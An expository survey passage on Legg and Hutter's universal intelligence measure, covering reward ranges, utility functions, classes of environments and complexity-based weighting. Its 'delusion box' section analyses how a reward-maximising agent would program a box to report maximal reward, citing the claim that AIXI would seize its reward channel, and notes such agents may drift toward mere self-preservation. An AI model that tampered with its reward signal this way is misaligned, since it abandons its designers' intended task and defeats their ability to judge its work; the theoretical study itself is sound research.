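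Alexander gives the example of a robotic surgeon that can make worse and worse mistakes, all of them still significantly better than killing the patient. For readers who doubt that medicine works like this, he offers a mathematical task in which the agent writes down theories of arithmetic and gets more reward for logically stronger ones. The agent can start from the usual axioms and repeatedly add the statement that the theory so far is consistent, which makes each theory stronger than the one before. It can then add the statement that all of these theories combined are consistent, which gives a theory stronger than every one in the series.

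Real numbers can still rank these outcomes correctly if the series gets rewards of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, and *y* gets 1. Alexander recognises that measurements can preserve the order if the gaps between them shrink, but he requires a minimum gap. An agent that knows the result of each action, however, needs only the order.

Another reply is that a very large reward is a good enough substitute for an infinite one. Alexander answers with an environment that has two buttons. The red button always gives a reward of 1. The blue button gives an infinite reward on presses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and nothing on other presses. If a million replaces the infinite reward, the blue button stops being worthwhile after press 1,048,576, because its next reward is another 1,048,576 presses away and the red button would give more in that time. The reward could instead grow with the waiting time, but Alexander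 objects that the designers would then be building the right answer into the reward, which they can do only in environments they fully understand. This objection is weaker against Υ, because nobody designs its environments one by one, and the class already contains computable environments whose rewards grow in the right way, scaled down to stay within the cap.

The size of the gaps between rewards matters when outcomes are uncertain. If death has a reward of −1, an ordinary recovery 0, and a more comfortable recovery 0.001, an agent will accept a risk of death of almost one in a thousand for the added comfort. Changing the numbers changes the acceptable risk but can't make it zero. A goal that rules out any added risk of death for any amount of comfort therefore violates continuity, and no real-valued reward can represent it.

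Probably few people have such goals. Almost every medical decision slightly changes the chance of death, so a surgeon who ranked survival above any amount of comfort would hardly ever have reason to consider comfort. Alexander's conclusion about artificial general intelligence also goes further than his argument supports. Even if a reward can't represent a task exactly, an agent trained on other rewards could still attempt that task.

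Alexander suggests training agents on comparisons between actions instead of on numerical rewards, or taking the rewards from number systems that include infinite quantities. The simplest system he considers can make a patient's death infinitely bad, but it fails for longer hierarchies of goods. He thinks the surreal numbers, which contain all the well-known systems of this kind, are the most promising, though he hesitates to call them practical.

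He also suggests that intelligence might have this structure, in which case any real-valued score would misrepresent some differences between agents. Υ compresses differences at the top. Because no score exceeds 1, the gaps between successive scores in any endless rising series must shrink towards zero.

### Rewards below zero

Legg and Hutter allow only rewards between 0 and 1, which excludes some goals that satisfy all four of the older conditions. One is the goal of never breaking a vase, where a break is equally bad whenever it happens. Every history with a break must then have the same total reward, *c*. The agent could always break the vase in the next cycle, and later rewards cannot lower the total, so the rewards given so far can never exceed *c*. An agent that never breaks the vase therefore also gets at most *c*, which is no more than an agent that breaks it. With negative rewards,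 the goal is easy to express. The environment gives a reward of 1 at the start and −1 if the vase breaks.

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Alexander and Hutter (2021) extend the range of rewards so that it runs from −1 to 1. They define the dual of an environment as the same environment with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual of an agent reacts to each reward as the original would react to a punishment of the same size. If an agent earns 0.3 in an environment, its dual earns −0.3 in the dual environment.

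They show how to modify a reference machine so that every environment has the same complexity as its dual. Each program starts with an extra bit that specifies whether to reverse the rewards. On such a machine, an agent and its dual have opposite scores:

Υ(dual of π) = −Υ(π)

The symmetric version of the measure has a natural zero, because an agent that ignores rewards is its own dual and must score 0. For example, an agent that always moves left gains in environments that reward moving left, but loses just as much in their duals. In the original measure, the same agent gets a positive score by luck. The lowest possible score in the symmetric version is the negative of the highest.

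Because scoring very low is as hard as scoring very high, Alexander and Hutter also consider using the absolute value of Υ, which would measure how consistently an agent pushes its reward to either extreme. They regard Υ as a valid measure of performance and its absolute value as a valid measure of this more general ability.

Negative rewards complicate the theory. If an environment alternates between rewards of 1 and −1 forever, the total never converges, so Alexander and Hutter exclude such environments. Attitudes to risk also start to matter. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares an agent with a copy that stops playing once it has earned a certain amount, in environments where doing nothing gives a reward of 0. Stopping can increase the total only if rewards can be negative. Suppose that, in ten equally weighted environments, continuing adds 0.1 in nine and loses 0.8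 in the tenth. Υ is higher for the agent that continues, because the changes sum to 0.1, but a cautious person might prefer the copy that stops.

Alexander proposes a way to compare agents that ignores how much more reward one earns than another. Each environment counts as one vote for the agent that earns more there, and a rule from the theory of elections with infinitely many voters decides the winner. Such rules exist, but mathematicians have proved that the only ones anyone can specify explicitly are those in which a single environment decides every election.

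### Utility functions in place of rewards

Another option is to replace the agent's reward signal with a utility function over histories. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes AIXI as the special case in which utility at each step is the current reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* extends AIXI to continuous utility functions. This raises the question of what an unfinished history is worth, because Hutter's universal mixture includes environments that may stop responding.

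One example in the paper has two actions. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a probability of 1/2 that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The agent multiplies rewards by 1/2 in the first cycle, 1/4 in the second, and so on. Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. If the end of the interaction means death, with no further reward, always choosing action 2 is worth

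2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the safe action is better.

The paper's alternative treats the missing part of the history as unknown and assumes the worst continuation. The smallest reward in this environment is 1, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per cycle. This raises the value of action 2, the risky action, by 2/3 to 4/3, which makes it the better choice. The two interpretations agree when the smallest possible reward is 0. Cole Wyeth and Hutter, who wrote the paper, know of no strong argument that an environment's failure to respond amounts to death, and they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

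Utility also needs an upper limit. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that under certain assumptions, one of which de Blanc calls perhaps not so plausible, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined. Making an environment's program ten bits longer divides the environment's weight by 1,024, but it can raise the payoff from ten billion to a number with ten billion digits. The weighted payoffs then don't shrink, so their sum has no definite value.

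For bounded, continuous and computable utility functions, the change adds no goals to those Υ already covers. If a utility function has values between 0 and 1, an environment can convert it into ordinary rewards. After each cycle, the environment gives enough reward to raise the total to the lowest utility that any continuation could still have. The total never falls, and continuity ensures that it approaches the utility of the full history. This method doesn't work for the vase goal, which isn't continuous because the agent can still lose all the utility however long the vase has survived.

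The goal is now in the agent instead of the environment. Wyeth and Hutter define an agent of this kind, but not a new intelligence score. A forum post, *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, suggests a score that averages over utility functions, with more weight on simple ones, so that nobody needs to know the agent's own goal. But if the agent doesn't find out which utility function applies, the average is a single utility function. The score would then measure how well the agent serves that average, so an agent that skilfully pursued its own goal could do badly.

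### An agent that sets its own reward

Even a reward that represents a goal perfectly may be open to manipulation. Ring and Orseau (2011) study this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* with an imaginary "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. Each action includes both a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world beyond it. At first the box passes observations and rewards through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace any of them.

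Once an agent that maximises reward is confident enough that the box exists, it will program the box to report the highest reward in every cycle. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let *r* be the average reward it expects to earn without using the box if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least *p*, and not using it is worth at most *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*), so the agent uses the box by the time *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*). This threshold is about 67% if *r* is 0.5 and about 91% if *r* is 0.9. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar argument, that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

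Υ counts reward earned this way in full. The box and the world beyond it form one environment, which belongs to the class if it is computable and its total reward is capped. The total is capped if, for example, the box can report at most 2^(−k) in cycle *k*. An agent that does the intended task might earn 0.6 in this environment, while one that uses the box from the start earns 1. The definition does not distinguish the intended task from the shortcut, because the goal is whatever produces reward.

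Whether the agent should count as intelligent depends on whose goal matters. Ring and Orseau observe that the agent is only doing its job, though it probably fails at the task its designers wanted. Discovering the box and working out how to program it also took some ability. This can reasonably be called intelligence in Legg and Hutter's sense, but it is little evidence of other abilities, because an agent with a working box has nothing more to solve. Nor does a high score assure designers that a system will do the task they meant to reward.

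Replacing reward with utility doesn't solve the problem if the utility depends on what the agent observes. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that tries to make a particular sequence of observations occur, and one that tries to predict its observations correctly. Both use the box, and unlike the reward maximiser, they have to block out the real world to do so. An agent that seeks knowledge doesn't use the box, because it learns nothing from signals it has programmed itself. If the environment can also change an agent's code, the reward maximiser may come to behave like an agent that only tries to survive.

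*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its raw inputs. An agent that cares about the state of a vase would then gain nothing from a false image of it intact. This approach requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that agents with inaccurate models face simpler dangers, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions could in principle penalise using a delusion box, since histories include actions, but the designer would need to know in advance which actions program the box.

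### Capable agents that ignore the reward

The knowledge-seeking agent avoids the delusion box, but its Υ score may be far too low. If it uses only observations and ignores rewards, it scores exactly 0 in Alexander and Hutter's symmetric version of Υ, however well it investigates its surroundings. An agent that repeats one action forever also scores 0, so taking the absolute value of the scores doesn't distinguish the two.

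The same problem arises in the original version. In the Two Coins Game with coins that land heads 80% of the time, an agent could learn the bias exactly and still always guess 0. It would earn no more than an agent that always guesses 0 without having learned anything.

Legg and Hutter argue that if an agent has no objective, or no wish to act on its surroundings, its intelligence would be unobservable and "of no practical consequence". This is fair for an agent that does nothing, but it doesn't cover an agent that pursues a goal other than the reward. A chess program that ignores the reward for winning and reliably steers strong opponents into stalemate is clearly skilled, and its opponents could observe that skill. Υ includes environments that reward stalemate, but the program would do well only in those.

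Legg and Hutter could accept the low score, because their definition concerns success at many different goals and the program pursues only one. That defence is weaker for a system that could pursue any goal but happens not to pursue the reward. Υ scores a policy, which is what the agent does after each history, and leaves out what the same system would do under different instructions. A program that follows written instructions may ignore a reward signal until someone instructs it to maximise that signal. In this framework, the program with the new instructions is a different agent, and its score may be much higher.

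A low score is therefore weak evidence that a system lacks ability, while a high score is stronger evidence that it has ability. To measure what a system can do, one might take its highest score under any set of instructions. This would require limiting what the instructions may contain, because long enough instructions could include the solutions, and the score would then partly measure the writer's ability.

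## Which environments should count

Even if a reward represents a goal well, an agent's score depends on the environments in which it has to earn that reward. Legg and Hutter include nearly every environment a computer could simulate. Most alternatives leave out environments in which good and bad agents would score alike, or which nobody is likely to encounter. The table compares the main proposals.

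| Class | Includes | Leaves out | Agents that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable, total reward at most 1 | Every environment whose probabilities a program can calculate | Environments that no program can calculate | Fast learners of simple patterns |
| Lower-semicomputable | The same, plus environments that may stop responding | Environments that no program can even approximate from below | Agents that avoid ending the interaction |
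| Finite-state | Environments with a fixed amount of memory | Tasks that need unlimited memory | Agents with limited memory |
| Reward-sensitive and balanced | Environments where actions always still matter and random play earns 0 | Dead ends, and worlds that are kind or hostile to random play | Agents that keep adapting |
| Games | Short, repeatable tasks with a scored result | Endless tasks and one-off decisions | Bold experimenters |
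| Extended | Environments that can also simulate the agent | Incomputable environments | Agents that can predict their own behaviour |
| Human tasks | Tasks that people care about | Everything else | Specialists in those tasks |

### The widest classes

Legg and Hutter exclude incomputable environments partly because no computer could run a test in one, and partly because most would have little structure for an agent to learn. They regard the computable environments as the largest reasonable class. They argue that a broader measure would seem to contradict the Church–Turing thesis, the widely accepted view that a Turing machine can carry out any well-defined method of calculation.

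Hutter's own mixture nevertheless covers a broader class, the lower-semicomputable environments. For these, a program can produce estimates of each probability that rise towards the true value, but there may be no way to tell how close they are. For example, an agent's actions might spell out a computer program, which the environment runs, sending the next observation only when the program finishes. If it never finishes, the agent waits forever. The environment's rule is definite, but nobody can calculate its probabilities in general, because no method can tell, for every program, whether it will finish.

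The larger class, the lower-semicomputable environments, is easier to handle mathematically because a program can list its members and their universal mixture is itself a member. No program can list all the computable environments and nothing else. If one could, a second program could work through the list and, in cycle *n*, produce an observation to which the *n*th environment gives a probability of at most about 1/2. The second program would then be a computable environment that differs from every one on the list. Counting an environment's silence as zero reward favors agents that avoid silence.

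The cap on total reward also affects which agents do well. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring Universal Intelligence*, describe an environment that shows a ball in one of three cells and rewards the agent for pressing the matching button. The reward is 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on. An agent that earns nothing in the ten rounds it takes to discover the rule can earn at most 1/1,024 in all the remaining rounds. Some environments in the class give their rewards late, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that delaying rewards generally takes a longer program, so these environments count for less. They would drop the cap and average the reward over a finite number of cycles.

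### Traps

A class of environments is learnable if some agent eventually earns about as much reward per cycle in every one of them as it could have earned by knowing the environment from the start. Traps, which are early actions that forfeit all later reward, make this impossible. Hutter's pair of environments, in which one action leads to heaven and the other to hell, shows why.

An agent that goes left with probability *p* loses an average of 1 − *p* per cycle if heaven is on the left, and *p* if heaven is on the right. At least one of these losses is 1/2 or more. Experience can't reduce that loss, because the agent discovers which environment it is in only by making the irreversible choice. Any class that contains both environments is therefore unlearnable, including the class of all computable environments.

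This is consistent with Leike's theorem that, in every computable environment, the expected gap between the value achieved by an agent using Thompson sampling and the best possible value shrinks to zero. Leike measures the gap from the agent's current position. Once the agent is in hell, every policy earns nothing, so the gap is zero and the theorem still holds.

Traps can also hide differences between careful and careless agents. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* describes a "Garden of Eden" environment with one forbidden action. An agent that takes this action with probability 1% each turn has the same expected total reward, 0, as an agent that takes it with probability 99%, because over infinitely many turns both are certain to take it. Yet the first agent has a 37% chance of avoiding it for 100 turns, while the second has only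 a 1% chance of avoiding it on the first turn.

Υ is well defined even in environments with traps. But if the agent has no warning of a trap, its score there depends on its initial guess and doesn't measure how well it learns.

### Second chances and limited memory

One way to exclude traps is to count only ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next observation and reward depend only on the latest observation and action. Such a process is ergodic if the agent can get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

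Ergodic Markov decision processes, in which an agent always gets a second chance, are learnable. Hutter proved that if any agent can learn a class of environments, so can an agent that plans as AIXI does but uses a mixture over that class alone. Legg and Hutter list ergodic Markov decision processes among the cases this theorem covers, along with prediction, classification and choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe consider the ergodic class too narrow. They argue that agents get no second chance in many real environments, and that agents that always have one tend to be greedier and less reflective.

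Finite-state environments, another restricted class, can keep track of the past only through a fixed number of internal states. This excludes, for example, an environment that gives a reward in every prime-numbered cycle forever, because it would have to count without limit. The loss is small in practice, since every real computer has finite memory too. The restriction also lets a program calculate an agent's exact value by solving a set of linear equations, if the agent is finite-state as well and later rewards are discounted.

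Finite-state environments don't fit Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward. If an agent can return to a state and earn the same reward again, it can do so indefinitely, and the total has no limit. Under the cap, the agent can therefore earn a reward only when it leaves a state for good. An environment with ten states can give at most nine such rewards, and after that the agent's actions no longer affect its total. A measure based on finite-state environments needs to discount or average rewards instead.

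### Actions that always matter

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe look for a class between the ergodic environments and all computable ones. They point out that many simple environments are useless for comparing agents. For example, an environment that gives a reward of 1 after the first action and 0 after every later one satisfies Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, but every agent gets the same score in it.

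Their first condition is reward sensitivity, which they define for environments without chance. An environment is *n*-actions reward-sensitive if, after any sequence of actions, the agent still has two continuations of equal length, at most *n* actions long, that lead to different total rewards. This rules out heaven and hell, where rewards no longer depend on the agent. A small *n* also rules out environments that give no reward for thousands of cycles.

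The condition excludes some familiar games, such as draughts, where a player can reach a position in which every move loses against a good enough opponent. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest changing the scoring so that losing in 45 moves is better than losing in 25.

Reward sensitivity doesn't make the class learnable. Suppose one door leads permanently to a region where rewards range from 0 to 0.1, and the other to a region where they range from 0.9 to 1. The agent's actions affect its rewards in both regions, so the environment is reward-sensitive. If a second environment has the doors reversed, any agent loses at least 0.45 per cycle on average in one of the two, compared with the best policy for that environment.

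The second condition is balance. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and an agent that acts at random must have an expected total of 0. If all rewards were positive, a random agent's total would increase with the length of the test.

In one example, a white ball and a black ball occupy two of three cells. Pressing a cell's button earns a reward of 1 if the cell holds the white ball, −1 if it holds the black ball, and 0 if it is empty. Four arrangements are equally likely. The white ball is in cell 1 in two of them, and the black ball is never in that cell.

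| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always presses button 1 | 1/2 |
| Always presses button 2 | −1/4 |
| Always presses button 3 | −1/4 |
| Presses at random | 0 |
| Always presses the white ball's button | 1 |

The first agent does fairly well without learning anything, so balance removes only some of the luck. In Alexander and Hutter's symmetric measure, the agent's loss in the dual environment cancels this gain. Balance guarantees a score of 0 in each environment only for the random agent.

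Requiring balance, meaning that random play earns 0 on average, also excludes many useful tasks. A random player almost always loses to a strong chess opponent, and random typing almost never produces a working program. Testers could rescale the rewards to meet the requirement, but they would have to do this for each task.

Hernandez-Orallo (2010), in *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence*, proposes a class of environments for such tests. According to *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (2012), these environments consist of spaces and other agents that can together express any computation. The paper points out that the choice of other agents matters, because doing well among agents comparable to bacteria or sea sponges is not necessarily a sign of social intelligence. *On the universality of cognitive tests*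 (2013) concludes that a prototype test of this kind "does not measure intelligence properly".

### Games

In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) propose games as a class of environments that is easier to use. They define a game as a system of rules with outcomes of different value, which an agent can influence by acting on full or partial knowledge of the state. They include only games that end after a finite number of moves and run quickly on a computer. They concede that any such restriction introduces a bias, but argue that games are still varied and that many people already care about them.

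Because games can start again, a fatal mistake ends only one game. Schaul and colleagues go further and ignore any reward the agent earns during a learning phase. The agent decides when to end this phase and can't return to it. The environment then resets, and the score is the average reward over the games the agent completes after that. An agent that can work out a good strategy by reasoning may skip the learning phase, while one that evolves a strategy through thousands of quick failures may spend most of its time in it.

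Both kinds of agent can get a fair score this way, but the measure gives no credit for caution while learning. That suits chess better than surgery, where mistakes made while learning also matter.

### Environments that simulate the agent

*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) enlarges the class of environments instead. In an extended environment, observations and rewards can depend on what the agent would have done in a different situation. The environment computes this by running a copy of the agent on an imaginary history. The real agent runs outside the environment, which can't alter it.

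Alexander and colleagues propose measuring an agent's self-reflection with a variant of Υ that averages the agent's value over these environments. By self-reflection they mean choosing actions partly by considering how one would behave in hypothetical situations. They argue that many of the rewards would seem random and unpredictable to an agent that never does this.

One example is their Tempting Button environment, in which a button appears in 25% of turns and the agent earns 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In the other 75%, the agent's action makes no difference. The environment simulates what the agent would have done if there had been a button, and gives −1 if it would have pushed and 1 if it wouldn't have. Always pushing earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn on average, and never pushing earns 0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000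 steps each. Three averaged between −0.45 and −0.50, close to the average for always pushing, and the best averaged −0.24.

Extended environments can also distinguish agents that score the same under Υ. Suppose one agent always takes action *a*. A second agent also takes *a*, unless its previous action was *b*, in which case it takes *b* again. Since the second agent starts with *a*, it never takes *b*, and the two behave identically in every ordinary environment. But an extended environment can simulate each agent on a history whose last action is *b*, and reward only the one that responds with *a*.

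Alexander and colleagues use this to modify agents with what they call a reality check. If the history contains an action that the agent would not have taken, the modified agent repeats one fixed action from then on. This never happens in an ordinary environment, so the agent's Υ score stays the same. They tested the change on two learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, which had to balance a pole on a moving cart while avoiding penalties based on simulations. One setting penalized an agent for acting differently from how it would have acted if all its past rewards had been 0, and the other for acting differently from a copy with half its learning rate. In ten runs of 10,000 episodes each, the reality check significantly improved both algorithms in both settings.

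This is weak evidence that the measure captures self-reflection. Alexander and colleagues themselves say the modified agent does better because its hypothetical behaviour is trivial, which makes the environment easier to predict. In their simplest environment that rewards ignoring rewards, an agent that always takes the same action gets a perfect result without self-reflection. Their argument therefore depends on the average over many environments, which nobody has calculated.

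The extension is less radical than it looks, because the ordinary class already contains environments with a copy of a particular agent built in. But their programs must include that agent's code, so if the code is a million bits long, their weight may be negligible. An extended environment receives the code of the agent being tested, so its own program can stay short.

Such environments matter if others decide how to treat an agent by predicting what it would do. Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory, is an extreme case. A player can take a closed box alone or together with a small visible prize. A reliable predictor had already put a large prize in the box only if it expected the player to take the box alone. Philosophers disagree about the right choice. Alexander and colleagues note that if the environment makes its prediction by simulating the agent, the best policy is clearly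 to take only the closed box.

### Tasks that people care about

Another objection to Legg and Hutter's class is that most computable environments have nothing to do with what people want from machines. Suppose people care about a million tasks, and each needs a program of at least 100 bits. The combined weight of these tasks in Υ is then less than 10⁻²⁴, so an agent could fail at all of them and lose almost none of its score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that complex environments contain many simple patterns, which gives some reason to expect ability in simple environments to carry over to complex ones, though the definition of Υ doesn't guarantee this.

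*From AGI to ASI* discusses this objection and considers limiting the class to tasks of "current and future human interest". A hard limit would remove all other environments, which can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with three environments, the specialist does far better than the generalist if only the 5-bit environment counts.

According to *From AGI to ASI*, a hard limit would also invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. This is because an agent that plans with the restricted mixture gives every excluded environment a weight of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies weights by probabilities, so no amount of evidence can raise that weight. The agent may therefore never recognise a task that nobody thought to include.

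A soft limit would give other environments less weight without excluding them. Dividing an environment's weight by 1,024 adds at most ten bits to the bound on total prediction loss there, so the agent can still learn. But someone has to decide which tasks deserve more weight, and nobody can yet list the tasks that will be of interest in the future. *From AGI to ASI* warns that restricting the class requires strong additional assumptions, at least implicitly. Yet its own informal definition of superintelligence refers to "tasks and domains of human interest and activity", with the full class serving only as theoretical support.

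In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence* (2009), Ben Goertzel wants to avoid both excessive mathematical generality and excessive anthropomorphism. His *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) defines "pragmatic general intelligence" as the ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to one prior over goals and another over environments. The priors make explicit how much each goal and environment counts. Someone interested in household robots could give most of the weight to cleaning and kitchens. That would make the score more relevant to household robots, but two people with different priors could rank the same agents differently, and the definition wouldn't determine who was right.

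A second version of Goertzel's measure adjusts for the computation an agent uses. Schaul and colleagues call this kind of adjustment seriously flawed. If the adjustment is a simple division, a random agent that earns 0.1 with one unit of computation scores 0.1, which is higher than the 0.0009 scored by an agent that earns 0.9 with 1,000 units. Schaul and colleagues would instead give every agent the same time budget.

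### Generality relative to a family of tasks

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that this dependence on a choice of tasks is unavoidable. On this view, it makes no sense to call a system generally intelligent without specifying a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a measure of performance and a limit on resources.

Part of the argument is a dilemma about systems that can supposedly solve any problem. If the tasks include everything, some are impossible for any program, such as deciding whether an arbitrary program will finish. If the tasks are limited so that a system can solve them all, "any problem" means only the problems within those limits. Υ avoids the first difficulty because it averages performance and doesn't require success everywhere, but the second still applies because Υ covers a particular class of environments with particular weights. Leike's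 proof about rankings of agents, described earlier, supports the same conclusion.

Majumdar also argues that generality is fragile, because an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system lose it. The argument is most convincing for definitions with a pass mark. Suppose a system must succeed at 90% of tasks and succeeds at 90.5%. Moving 1% of the total probability to tasks it fails reduces its success rate to about 89.6%, so it no longer qualifies. Average performance is more stable, because if performance on each task lies between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the probability changes the average by at most 0.01.

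The average can still fall sharply if "small" means that each task changes only slightly. A system might answer every question in a test correctly but fail when someone rewords them. Each new question would be close to an old one, but all the probability would have moved to tasks that the system fails. The theorem can't settle whether real systems have such weaknesses, which is an empirical question.

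The argument therefore rules out an absolute notion of generality but still allows useful comparisons. A system that does well in a thousand varied occupations is general only relative to those occupations. Its record is still better evidence of how it would do in a new occupation than success at a thousand chess variants would be.

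## How environments are weighted

The weights determine how much an agent's success in each environment counts toward its score. In some classes of environments, equal weights give every agent the same score, even though they may seem the neutral choice.

### Why equal weights can make every agent tie

Suppose an agent acts twice, choosing 0 or 1 each time, and gets a reward of 1/2 or 0 after each action. If rewards don't depend on chance, an environment is a list of six rewards, with a first reward for each of the two possible first actions and a second reward for each of the four possible pairs of actions. Each reward has two possible values, so there are 2⁶ = 64 environments. Weighting them equally gives each a weight of 1/64.

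Whatever the agent does first, 32 of the 64 environments reward it. Whatever it does second, 16 of those 32 reward it again, and 16 of the other 32 reward it for the first time. In 16 environments, then, every agent earns 1, in 32 it earns 1/2, and in 16 it earns nothing, so its average is 1/2. An agent that repeats rewarded actions does no better on average than one that abandons them.

Four of the 64 environments apply the same rule both times. One rewards both actions, one rewards neither, one rewards only 0 and one rewards only 1. A learner starts with 0, repeats it if it earns a reward and otherwise switches to 1. A contrarian also starts with 0, but switches to 1 if it earns a reward and otherwise repeats 0.

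| Environment rewards | Learner | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| Both actions | 1 | 1 |
| Neither action | 0 | 0 |
| Only 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 0.625 | 0.375 |

If these four environments shared half of the total weight and the other 60 shared the rest, the learner would score about 0.56 and the contrarian about 0.44. Learning raises an agent's score only if the weights favour environments in which past rewards are evidence about future ones.

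In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008), Bill Hibbard proved a general version of the tie for finite-state environments that never return to an earlier state. If all environments with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent's score is the average of the possible rewards. The proof pairs environments that are identical except for the reward for one action in one state. The agent acts the same way in both until it reaches that state, and it never returns to it, so each possible reward is equally likely there.

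Equal weights cause a tie only if environments never repeat a state. The four environments in the table are the machines with only one state, and they favour the learner even with equal weights. Hibbard argues that the no-repeat condition is realistic because the second law of thermodynamics prevents the universe from returning exactly to an earlier state. People can still predict events because new situations resemble old ones. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

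### The argument from Occam's razor

Many unequal weightings would meet that requirement. Legg and Hutter's argument for 2^(−K) has six steps:

1. An agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and many environments are consistent with everything it has observed.
2. To judge which of them is most likely, it needs some preference that doesn't come from the observations.
3. The rational preference is for simpler environments.
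4. A measure of intelligence should, on average, reward agents that have this preference, so simpler environments should have more weight.
5. The simplicity of an environment depends on the length of its shortest program.
6. Each extra bit should halve the weight, because a bit has two possible values.

The two-step example supports the first two steps. After a first reward, 32 environments remain possible, and for either second action, each possible reward occurs in the same number of them.

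In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject the third step. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely. They argue that scientists find simplicity and complexity side by side, as when elementary particles combine to form galaxies or organic molecules to form mammals. They also ask why scientists should choose one hypothesis when they could make predictions under every plausible one. Dominitz and Manski point out that machine learning's arguments for simplicity concern the amount of computing required and how well predictions carry over to new data, not whether the truth is likely to be simple.

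Some of this criticism doesn't apply to Υ. Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine, and the universal mixture keeps every hypothesis that fits the data. The galaxy example is also weak, because a short set of physical laws could produce a very complicated object. But the central objection stands. Legg and Hutter say that people generally consider the preference for simplicity rational and point to intelligence tests that reward it, but neither fact shows that simpler environments are more likely.

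The first of two partial replies is mathematical. If infinitely many environments have positive weights with a finite total, the weights must eventually approach zero. Hibbard accepts that this makes low weights inevitable for very complex environments. But the argument doesn't determine where the decline should start, so a weighting could peak at a complexity of 1,000 bits.

Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* gives the other reply. If scientific laws govern the world, a short program can state each law once and apply it to many observations, so looking for short programs is a way to discover those laws. This is a good reason to prefer short programs in a world like ours, but it is less clear why the same preference should determine the weights of all computable environments, including those unlike ours.

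The fifth step makes the weights depend on the reference machine. Hibbard proved that a reference machine can be designed so that almost the whole score depends on one chosen environment. He therefore recommends basing the weights on an ordinary programming language that works with numbers, since people describe the physical world largely in numbers.

The sixth step needs a better justification than the fact that a bit has two values. Dividing the weight by four for each extra bit would also give a finite total, and it would increase the generalist's lead in the earlier three-environment example from about four times the specialist's score to nearly seven times. *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity* (Andreev, 2017) uses a theorem by Leonid Levin that provides a better justification. For any weighting that has a finite total and that a program can approximate from below, there is a constant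 such that no object gets more than that constant times 2^(−K). This gives anyone who wants to avoid neglecting environments to which another such weighting gives substantial weight a reason to choose 2^(−K), although the constant may be very large.

### Complex environments and difficult ones

Hibbard objects that the fourth step confuses questions with answers. In Solomonoff's method of prediction, programs are possible answers, and a shorter answer is better if it fits the data. In Υ, programs are the questions, and longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should have more weight. Hibbard included this point in the 2009 conference version of his paper even though the reviewers had discouraged it.

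An environment with a longer program isn't always harder, though. The elaborate environment described earlier, for example, gives full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. Hibbard's objection requires a measure of difficulty, which program length doesn't provide.

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a finite game without hidden information can't be very difficult if its rules are short. For example, a short program could play chess perfectly by containing the rules and examining every possible continuation. The same method works for any such game, so the simplest perfect player is never much longer than the program for the game itself. Chess is hard because of the computing time, since no real computer could finish examining all the continuations.

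Harder environments could be given more weight if the class were limited to finitely many environments. Hibbard proposes lower and upper limits on their size. The lower limit stops a few tiny environments from dominating the score, and the upper limit means the weights no longer have to approach zero. In the three-environment example, weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 for the 2-bit, 3-bit and 5-bit environments would give the specialist a score of 0.61 and the generalist 0.40, which reverses the original ranking.

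The timing of rewards also affects how much difficult environments count. Agents generally take longer to learn complex environments, so they gain little from learning them when later rewards are discounted. Hibbard warns that lucky early choices in simple environments may then count for more than good choices in very difficult ones. He suggests giving agents more time in environments with more states.

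### Penalising slow programs

Legg and Hutter suggest two weightings that depend on running time as well as program length. They think it reasonable not to call a very short program simple if it takes an enormous time to run. Both weightings also avoid the problem that no program can compute K.

The first uses a measure of complexity that Levin introduced in 1973:

Kt(x) = the minimum of [length of p + log₂(running time of p)], over all programs p that output x

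Doubling the running time raises Kt by as much as adding one bit to the program. The weight 2^(−Kt) equals 2^(−length) divided by the running time, where both belong to the program that gives the minimum. A search for Kt can stop, unlike a search for K. Once the search has found a program with a total of 20, a 12-bit program needs to be run for at most 2⁸ = 256 steps, because after that it can't lower the total.

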